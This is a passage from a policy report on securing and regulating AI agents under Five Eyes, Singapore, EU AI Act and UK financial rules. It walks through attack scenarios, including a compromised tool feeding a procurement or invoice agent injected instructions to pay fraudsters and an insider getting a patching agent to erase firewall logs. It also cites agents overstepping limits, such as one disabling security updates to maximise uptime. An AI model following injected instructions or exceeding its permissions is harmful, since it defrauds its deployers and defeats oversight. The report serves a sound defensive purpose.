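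The best argument for Singapore's position is that the risk of a task depends on how the firm sets up the agent. Bank of Singapore's agents work with sensitive details of customers' wealth, but they only draft memos, and staff make every decision. A strict ban on sensitive tasks would rule out this use but permit a careless deployment that involved no sensitive data. A firm that avoids agents still faces risk, because people who do the work by hand also make mistakes and fall for fraud.

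The Five Eyes limit is the safer default for a small firm that cannot test an agent or contain its failures. Singapore's approach suits a deployer with the staff to assess its own system, though such a firm would still have good reason to follow the stricter advice for irreversible actions that outsiders can influence, such as paying an invoice.

### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five classes.

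| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals or imitates its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's |
| Design and configuration | The firm sets the system up insecurely, for instance by checking permissions only at start-up | An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds |
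| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread a fault | Agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources, and later agents accept made-up results |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish why something happened or who is responsible | Several agents handle a wrong payment, and fragmented logs hide where the error began |

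The classes of risk overlap. In the agencies' main example of a behaviour risk, an agent installs software patches and has broad write access to the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is outside the IT group that should control it. The agent behaved badly, but the company could have prevented the harm by blocking requests from outside the IT group or by denying the agent access to the logs. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

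This matters because a deployer usually has more influence over an agent's privileges than over its behaviour. Some of the agencies' remedies for bad behaviour, such as training a model on simulated attacks, are available mainly to developers. The furniture maker cannot retrain a commercial model, but it can decide which accounts the model's tool calls can reach.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) placed the gym-booking agent described earlier in the behaviour class. The agent had also reserved classes further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, and it could not reverse its removal of the other customer from the waiting list. The case also shows a weakness in the low-risk rule, because most people would call booking a gym class low-risk, and a firm that looked only at the task would have approved it. The damage came from the actions the booking system let the agent take, so a risk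 assessment has to cover the actions available to an agent as well as its task.

### How an attacker misuses a procurement agent

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with a hypothetical procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to vendors. The attack develops in six steps:

1. To save staff time, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts.
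2. It reviews these permissions when it deploys the agent and never again.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop questioning it.
4. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The organisation had considered this tool low-risk.
5. Through the tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which its permissions allow.
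6. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so no alert sounds and the organisation discovers the fraud late.

Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone tricks a program, the deputy, into using authority that another party gave it. The attacker in this scenario never gains the right to approve payments. When the agent asks the financial system to pay, the system confirms that the agent may approve payments, but nothing checks who wanted the payment.

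A thief who copies an agent's password or key can act without the agent, and the organisation can respond by cancelling the stolen credential. Replacing the key does not help when the agent is a confused deputy, because the agent still holds its own genuine key and would use the new one to carry out the next false request.

The furniture maker might face the same attack through a program that turns PDFs into text. The program has no access to money and seems harmless, but the invoice agent reads everything it produces. An attacker who took over the program could add a sentence to an invoice saying that the finance director had approved an urgent transfer. If the payment tool accepted any request from the invoice agent, it would send the money.

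Several of the agencies' recommendations would interrupt the attack. Narrower permissions would prevent the agent from accessing contracts it does not handle. Using separate agents to read, coordinate and act would prevent the agent exposed to the compromised tool from paying anyone. The agencies also want system designers or operators to decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that could make this decision might be manipulated into not asking for approval. For third-party tools, they recommend a registry of trusted components and a software bill of materials, which lists the parts of a program.

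### Giving each agent an identity

To control what an agent does, a firm must first be able to tell it apart from other agents and from impostors. Many companies give a program a password or secret key and leave it unchanged for years, sometimes sharing it among several programs. The agencies warn against this because anyone who copies a shared key can pose as any program that uses it, and no one can tell from the logs which program acted.

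The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity. In a common arrangement, the agent's software signs messages with a private key that it never reveals, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A certificate from an authority that the firm trusts links the public key to a particular agent, such as "invoice-matching agent, accounts department".

The firm then keeps a registry of its agents and the role each may perform, and regularly compares it with the agents actually running. An agent that is running but not in the registry could be an intruder or an experiment somebody forgot to switch off. An entry with no running agent may mean that an old key still works and needs cancelling. Systems should refuse access to any agent or key not in the registry.

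Agents also need to authenticate one another. The agencies recommend mutual transport layer security for connections between agents and to other services. Both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the corresponding private keys, whereas when a person visits a secure website, usually only the site proves its identity. An impostor posing as the matching agent could not then send orders to the payment agent.

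This method establishes who is at each end of a connection, but it does not leave a signed copy of every message for an investigator to examine. The agencies therefore overstate its effect when they write that it ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. A signed record requires the sender to sign the command itself, which the agencies recommend separately.

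#### Checking permission at every action

An agent's permissions can change while its identity remains valid. Some systems check permissions only when an agent starts and keep using the result. If the invoice agent starts at nine and the firm withdraws its right to make payments at ten, such a system could still let it pay a bill at eleven. An attacker who takes control of the agent in the meantime could use the same outdated permission.

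The agencies therefore recommend a central service that checks the agent's identity and authority at each request. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential only when it needs one, and the credential should expire when the job is done. The agent should also provide attestation, which is cryptographic proof that it is running the expected, unmodified code.

These checks slow an agent down and give the firm another critical service to maintain. If the central service fails, either the invoice agent stops or the firm lets payments through unchecked. The agencies prefer systems that fail safely, so the payments should wait.

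Even perfect identity checks cannot show that an agent has a good reason for its request. An agent that has just followed a prompt injection still has the right key, runs the right code and may be acting within its permissions. So the firm also needs to limit what each agent may do for a particular requester.

#### Delegating authority

Delegation means passing some authority to an agent for a task. The agencies advise firms to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and to prohibit them from delegating without approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. In the invoice system, the record for one payment might look like this:

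| Granted by | Granted to | Authority | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | Supervising agent | Settle this week's matched invoices, up to €5,000 each | Friday, 17:00 |
| Supervising agent | Payment agent | Pay one invoice of €3,200 to the account on file | In ten minutes |

The payment tool can check both rows before it sends any money. If the payment agent requests €4,000, or sends its request an hour later, the tool rejects the request.

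Singapore's framework adds a rule that an agent's authority may not exceed that of the person who authorised it. If a clerk can approve payments only up to €5,000, the agent cannot pay €8,000 on the clerk's behalf, even if the finance director could use the same agent to do so. In effect, an action must be within both the agent's own permissions and the authority of the person it is acting for. When authority is delegated through a longer chain, the action must be within what was granted at every step.

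The rule prevents much of the confused deputy problem, because a requester with little authority gains nothing by going through a powerful agent. It works less well when nobody makes a request. The invoice agent starts when an email arrives, and the supplier who sent it has no authority inside the firm. The furniture maker would have to name a person or department whose authority applies, and if it chose the finance director for convenience, the limit would hardly restrict the agent. The rule also cannot stop a fraud that fits within the clerk's limit.

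#### Agents that create other agents

Some agents can create sub-agents to carry out parts of a task. The supervising agent might create one to investigate a disputed delivery, and that sub-agent might create two more to search emails and warehouse records. The agencies warn that operators cannot always see this happening. They advise giving each sub-task only the privileges it needs and withdrawing those privileges when the sub-task ends, but they do not explain how to give a new sub-agent an identity.

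Sub-agents could use their parent's key, but the logs would then record them all as one agent, and the firm could not cut off a faulty sub-agent without stopping its parent. Giving each sub-agent its own key would avoid this, but some process would have to add every new one to the registry, perhaps many times a minute. If the parent can register sub-agents itself, an attacker who manipulates the parent can also create trusted agents. If a person has to approve each one, the system loses most of the speed that made sub-agents attractive.

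Under Singapore's rule, no sub-agent can have more authority than the person at the start of the chain. But that person may not know that the sub-agents exist, and the rule does not determine how much of that authority each should receive. If the parent agent's model decides, the limit depends on the model's judgement when it ought to be built into the system. Until someone solves this, a cautious deployer could define a few types of sub-agent in advance, each with fixed permissions, and let the parent choose only among them. The parent could still start a search agent when it did not need one, but it could not create a new type with access to payments.

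### Controls in the harness

All these checks have to run outside the model. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) uses the word "harness" for the engineered system around one or more models. In an update to its guidance, ASD (2026) described a harness as the layer that handles planning, tool use, checks on output and coordination between agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* (2026) dates the update to 13 July. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report by Liu (2026), calls the harness the runtime layer of agentic AI.

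The July update covered using AI to find and repair security weaknesses. ASD concluded from recent tests that a good harness can matter as much as the model, and that mid-tier models in a capable harness can match the best models. Microsoft's MDASH, for example, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents that look for vulnerabilities, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them. ASD added that criminals can use the same methods.

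The model's name is therefore a poor guide for a deployer to what an agent can do. The furniture maker could keep the same model and still make its system much more capable by adding better planning, more tools and a second agent to check the first. A firm that reviewed only model changes would miss this increase in capability.

In September the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) released guidance on the harnesses of agentic systems in general. Its *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* describes the harness as affecting security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges organisations to put controls in the harness.

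If prompt injection has no complete fix, a firm needs limits that hold even when an attack succeeds, because a better prompt or a newer model can at most make attacks rarer.

However, "harness control" is broader than "structural control". The harness assembles the model's instructions and runs its tool calls, so a firm could edit the system prompt and say that it had improved the harness without adding any structural control. A deployer that buys a finished agent should therefore ask the vendor which limits the software enforces and which are only instructions.

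Other official bodies give similar advice. In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to use sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment), oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November for organisations that test AI's cyber capabilities, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

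### From advice to testable controls

The Five Eyes guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices. The agencies indicate which sections matter most to developers, vendors and operators, but they do not rank the practices or say which a small firm should adopt first. The furniture maker could reasonably start with narrow permissions, a payment limit in the software and logs that the agent cannot change. Its vendor would probably have to provide cryptographic attestation.

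More detailed standards would help buyers to ask for such features and auditors to check them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun two relevant projects. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on how existing standards for identity and authorisation could apply to agents. NIST invited comments on both documents, and neither imposed requirements.

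The separate overlay for multiple agents is useful because controls for one agent can focus on its identity and tools, while a group also needs controls on what its agents accept from one another. In May, Crowell & Moring listed NIST's agent standards initiatives among the developments likely to raise compliance expectations. That same month, the Five Eyes agencies referred readers to NIST's general frameworks on AI risk, secure software and network security, but listed no NIST standard specifically for agents.

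## The EU AI Act applied to agents

The European Union's AI Act is law, unlike the guidance from Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies, and firms that break it can face fines. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's strictest duties until December 2027.

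The Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission concludes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that this definition and that of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as those behind chatbots) are enough to cover agents.

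### High-risk uses

A firm's duties under the Act depend mainly on what its AI system is for, and the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, and the EU product laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to check that product. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

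The furniture maker's invoice agent is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list paying suppliers. Suppose the firm, which is in the EU, also buys a recruitment agent that reads applications, scores each candidate against the job description, rejects the weakest and invites the rest to interview. Annex III includes the recruitment and selection of people, so this agent is high-risk. A software firm built it on another company's language model and connected it to a CV reader and a calendar service from two more suppliers.

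The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

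Under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk, because its purpose stays the same. The law firm DLA Piper writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that the main question in employment is whether the system materially influences the decision. If the furniture maker's personnel manager reads only the ten applications the agent scored highest, the agent has in effect rejected everyone else.

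A provider can claim an exemption if its system only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. It cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. An agent that converts CVs to a common format might qualify, but one that scores candidates almost certainly would not.

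The software firm could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. The European Commission treats systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it explicitly includes agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that only books interview rooms could fall outside the rules if it is genuinely separable and does not affect how the other agents assess candidates.

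### Providers and deployers

Article 3 defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

| Party | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, which has separate duties |
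| Software firm | Provider of the high-risk recruitment system |
| Suppliers of the CV reader and calendar | Third parties that must agree in writing what help they will give the software firm |
| Furniture maker | Deployer |
| Candidates | People whom the furniture maker must inform about the system |

The software firm has most of the duties, although it did not make the model. Under Article 16, it must have the system assessed against the Act's requirements before sale, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking, register the system and correct faults. Article 43 lets the provider assess recruitment systems itself. As under IMDA's scheme, a firm that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

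A deployer can also become a provider later. Article 25 gives three ways this can happen:

- **It puts its own name on a high-risk system.** The furniture maker might rebrand the agent and offer it to the shops that sell its furniture. A contract can divide the duties differently in this case.
- **It substantially modifies a high-risk system.** It might replace the agent's language model with a cheaper one.
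- **It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.** It might set its customer-service agent to screen job applicants.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but must help the new provider. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. However, the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

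### General-purpose agents

Intended purpose is hardest to apply to an agent sold for general office work. Suppose the furniture maker never bought the recruitment agent, and its personnel manager instead asks a general office agent that already has access to the firm's email to rank 200 applicants and reject the bottom half.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, who counts as the provider of a high-risk system depends on how the vendor describes its agent. If the vendor presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, which makes the vendor the provider of a high-risk system. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not change this if the vendor's advertising showed the agent sorting CVs. But if the vendor clearly excludes recruitment in all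 its materials, a furniture maker that uses the agent to sort CVs may have changed its purpose and become the provider.

Neither result is satisfactory. The first makes an ordinary office product high-risk because of something most customers may never do with it, although it places the duties on the company that knows the product best. The second gives a furniture maker the duties of a software company, and the exclusion that shifts those duties also frees the vendor from having to help. Vendors will presumably prefer to exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion would protect candidates better if the vendor also made the agent refuse to score them.

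It is also unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. The manager's single request might count as a modification or only as misuse, which also falls outside the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Meanwhile, a cautious deployer could forbid its staff to use general agents for anything in Annex III and block the agents' access to job applications.

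### Event recording and log retention

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system.

The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For recruitment, the software firm has to work out which events are relevant. A log that recorded only each candidate's final score would probably be inadequate, because it would not show whether a fault began in the model or the CV reader. Recording the model version would also help identify modifications. But Article 12 does not list tool calls, prompts or approvals, and it does not require the tamper-proof logs that Singapore's framework recommends.

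Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for recruitment, since a rejected candidate might complain of discrimination later than that. However, data protection law limits how long firms can keep any personal data in the logs.

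The words "under their control" leave a gap when several companies run parts of an agent. The model company may hold the only full record of what its model received and produced, but neither retention duty applies to it because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system. The software firm therefore has to obtain those records by contract or make its own copy of each exchange.

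### Human oversight and the means to stop the agent

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The people overseeing the recruitment agent must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

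- understand what the agent can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves strangely;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

A safe state is more complicated for an agent than for a program that only displays a score. If the manager stops the recruitment agent halfway through 200 emails, some candidates will have received rejections and others will not. The agent should finish or cancel the email it is working on, send nothing more and leave a list of what it has done. The manager can reverse a score in the database but cannot unsend a rejection, so the software firm could hold the emails for a day before sending them.

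Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, so a firm that let the agent reject candidates without human involvement could comply with Article 14 and still violate the GDPR.

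Article 14's provision on automation bias is rather weak. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, which it might try to do with a training session or an on-screen warning. The article does not require the measurements of reviewers' behaviour that IMDA suggests, although a firm could use them to show that its oversight is effective. A later section covers the evidence on whether human approval works, which comes mostly from coding agents.

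The furniture maker must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Under Article 26, it must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the company has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, for instance because the agent rejects nearly everyone with a career break, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell candidates that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

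### Agreements with component suppliers

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service, component or process that the system uses. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

In the recruitment example, the software firm could ask the model company for notice of new versions and access to test them. It could also ask the maker of the CV reader how often the program misreads foreign qualifications. The Omnibus explicitly added models to the list of components. It also introduced fines for breaching these cooperation duties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly above the usual size limit, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

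These penalties may help a small software firm negotiate with a large model company, which would otherwise have little reason to offer more than its standard terms. But the Act does not fix the terms, and the two companies can disagree about what is "necessary". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers of tools and other components.

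Suppliers that release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence do not have to sign an agreement, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. The exemption is reasonable for a volunteer who publishes a small program and may not know who uses it. But it also covers many of the connectors an agent might use, such as a free MCP server for reading calendars. If that server leaks candidates' details, the software firm still has its own duties but has no supplier it can call on for help.

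### Modifications and changes planned in advance

Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples. Under Article 43, a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current deployer keeps using it.

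Agents change often and in small ways. The furniture maker might reword the agent's invitation email, which would hardly affect compliance. If it told the agent to prefer candidates who live nearby, that one sentence might disadvantage some ethnic groups and could then be a substantial modification, which would make the furniture maker a provider. Giving the agent a tool that searches candidates' social media would probably raise the same problem.

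Changes also come from suppliers, for instance when the model company releases a new version. Under an exception in Article 43 for systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in its initial assessment and documentation. This exception does not fit most agents well. The recruitment agent's model, for example, does not learn from the applications it reads, and it changes when its supplier replaces it.

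The definition in Article 3 is more helpful because it excludes any change the provider planned in its initial assessment. The software firm could describe in advance how it will adopt new model versions, which tests each must pass and what happens if one fails. The tests might check whether equally qualified men and women still receive similar scores. But the firm cannot assess a model that does not yet exist, and an authority might not accept a testing plan in place of an assessment.

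*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says the Act will work in practice only if it accounts for how often AI systems change. The AI Office is writing guidelines on substantial modification.

### What applies now and what comes later

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The technical standards that providers usually follow to show that their systems comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise firms. The Commission first proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and guidance, as CERRE explains, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

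| Date | What starts to apply | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; AI literacy | The agent must not use harmful manipulation; both firms must support their staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | The model company must document its model |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in force | Candidates must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
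| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of output from older generative systems | If the agent was on sale before August 2026, its provider must now meet any duty to mark the text it generates |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses | The duties on logs, oversight and supplier agreements begin |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products | No effect, but an agent that controlled a lift's brakes could be covered |

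So the furniture maker can use the recruitment agent today without meeting Article 26, but other parts of the Act still apply. Firms must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, though the Omnibus weakened this literacy duty and they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The bans and the transparency rules apply whether or not an agent is high-risk.

The model company has further duties if its model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it falls into this category. If it does, the company must consider how the model might behave as an agent.

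Some recruitment agents may be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If a provider has put a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling an unchanged agent to new customers in 2029. This gives vendors a reason to release products early and then avoid improving them. Few agents keep the same design for long, but it is uncertain whether replacing the language model alone would end the exemption.

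### The dispute over whether the Act fits agents

*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presents an analysis by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The analysis concluded that the Act regulates both the underlying model and the agent built on it, and it matched possible safeguards to particular articles. This supports the view that the Act covers agents, but it does not show that firms can comply with those articles.

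Gardhouse and Oueslati work at the same organisation but are more critical in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*. One of their concerns is that interactions between agents can cause harm even when no single model output is harmful. They write that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this risk but does not explain how to reduce it or whether model providers are responsible for it.

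Suppose a job site's agent forwards applications to the furniture maker's agent and learns which ones succeed. It might gradually stop forwarding older applicants, while the furniture maker's agent scores everyone it sees fairly. Each company could inspect its own agent and find nothing obviously wrong. The draft guidelines work well when one software firm has configured all the agents as a single system, but nobody designed this combination, and it is unclear who would be its provider. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* focuses on agents that interact across company boundaries, as these do, because agents under one provider's control raise different problems.

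The written agreements in Article 25 face a similar difficulty. They suit a recruitment agent with two known tools, but an agent that finds new tools as it works may use a tool from a supplier the provider has never heard of. The provider could solve this by allowing only tools from a fixed list, as IMDA suggests for MCP servers, though this would remove some of the flexibility customers want from an agent.

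*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of agents have duties under the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, as well as the AI Act.

Enforcement may be a bigger weakness than the Act's wording. The software firm assesses its own recruitment agent, so an outside authority may not examine it until something goes wrong. National authorities will supervise the agent, but the AI Office would have that role if the model company had built the agent itself. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process.

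Defenders of the Act can reply that its duties are technology-neutral. Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's autonomy, so the law already requires stronger measures for more autonomous agents. A statute written around the agents of 2024 would already look dated. The Omnibus names "Agentic AI" only as an emerging technology, in a list of codes for the bodies that carry out external assessments, and this adds no duties for deployers. The European Commission calls its views on agents preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

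The reply is convincing on whether the Act covers agents, but less so on whether companies can meet the duties when no single provider controls the whole system. The planned guidelines on Article 25 will have to address that problem.

A more basic mismatch is that the Act's high-risk rules depend on an agent's purpose, while Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies judge an agent largely by what it can access and whether people can undo its actions. The invoice agent could have permission to empty the firm's bank account and still fall outside Articles 12, 14 and 26, while a recruitment agent that can only write scores in a spreadsheet falls within them. This makes sense for a law that aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, since the furniture maker already has good reason to guard its own money. But an agent that is not high-risk under the Act may still be unsafe to run without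 a log or a way to stop it.

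## UK financial regulators and the banks' reported use of agents

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so its regulators apply existing laws to AI agents. Financial regulators have also asked firms what their agents do, which makes it possible to compare the rules with what firms report.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers. Banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies sent 196 responses, and 105 firms completed the full survey, which had detailed questions about agents. Of those firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026).

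### What the firms let their agents do

| What the agent does | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Supports people's decisions | 80% |
| Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acts with conditional autonomy, so a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Starts and carries out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm could have several kinds of agent. Only the last row counts as broad autonomy, and its 2% share is about two of the 105 firms. Other agents may also act without a person's approval. An agent in the second row may need none for any action its rules allow, so its safety depends on how well the firm wrote the rules.

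Firms mostly used agents for office productivity and writing software. About 16% used them to send automated messages to customers, rising to 34% when planned deployments are included. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year. This caution is close to the Five Eyes advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, although coding agents can also do serious damage.

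The survey was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. Firms with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer, and may also have been more willing to complete the full version. The 80% represents 84 firms. If none of the 91 respondents who didn't complete the full version had agents, the share among all 196 would be about 43%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on who answered the detailed questions.

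The percentages are also shares of firms, not of agents or customers, so a small insurer with one agent counts as much as a large bank with a thousand. Firms described their own systems, and some may not know about every agent their staff have set up. The two regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms only. They also warn against directly comparing the 86% of firms that used AI in this survey with the 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022.

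### Dependence on a few suppliers

Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, roughly the ones that matter most to the business. DIGIT gives the 2024 figures as 33% and 35%. The second figure rose sharply, but the respondents had changed, and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) counted "use cases" while the new survey counts systems. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not just agents.

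The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This concentration is a risk to the financial system as well as to each bank. Suppose ten banks each depend on a provider that fails on one day in a hundred. If they use different providers that fail independently, at least one bank will lose service on about 10% of days, but all ten will almost never lose it together. If they share one provider, all ten will lose service on 1% of days.

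Each bank has the same amount of downtime in both cases, so it couldn't see the difference from its own records or contract. Its customers would notice, because they could no longer use another bank during an outage.

A bank can negotiate for audits, notice of changes and compensation, much as Singapore's framework advises, but these terms do not create spare computing capacity. It can also arrange a backup provider, but there are so few large providers that many banks may choose the same one, which might not cope if they all switched to it at once.

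Some shared dependencies are also hard to see. Two banks might buy agents from different vendors without knowing that both products run on the same model. A faulty model update, a component compromised by an attacker, or a prompt injection that works on one agent could then affect both banks. In the survey, 34% of respondents cited limited transparency into outside AI systems as a constraint on using them, and 40% cited information security and operational resilience.

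The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, also warned in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that more sophisticated agents and openly available models were making cyber and operational risks more prominent. It added that shared technologies and providers were deepening the connections between firms, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

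Concentration also has benefits. A large cloud provider can probably afford better security than most of its customers, and forcing banks onto smaller suppliers could cause more outages in total. The 79% figure also counts relationships, which vary greatly in size and in how easily a firm could end them. An authority could sensibly examine the main suppliers on behalf of the whole sector. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 already lets the Treasury designate critical suppliers, and the financial regulators can then directly oversee the services those suppliers provide to the sector.

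### Policies without monitoring

Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about as many reported testing for data leakage or reviewing systems periodically. So at least four in ten had a policy but did not report monitoring their systems.

Some of them may have had little to monitor, since the question covered AI in general and a tool that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that assesses loans. But firms that buy in their agents particularly need monitoring, because a supplier's model update can change how an agent behaves and a written policy will not show the change.

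### The FCA's approach to agents

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, creates no new duties. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) explains that the FCA holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built the agent or bought it. UK rules give senior managers in financial firms defined responsibilities, and the FCA can take action against them personally. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) made this its main point.

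Firms must show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks this creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress. A manager who cannot get that information from a vendor therefore has a personal reason to refuse the product, but refusing is harder when most of the alternatives depend on the same few companies.

The FCA also refers to its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives. For example, a bank's agent might move a customer's spare cash into a savings account every Friday. If it moves money needed for rent and the rent payment fails, the bank would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

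Banks' customers will also have agents, such as the furniture maker's invoice agent. The FCA wants firms to work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. It also wants them to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all, and who would bear the loss from a wrong one. The FCA lets each firm decide whether to accept these instructions, so two banks could treat the same agent differently.

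#### When a technology company needs authorisation

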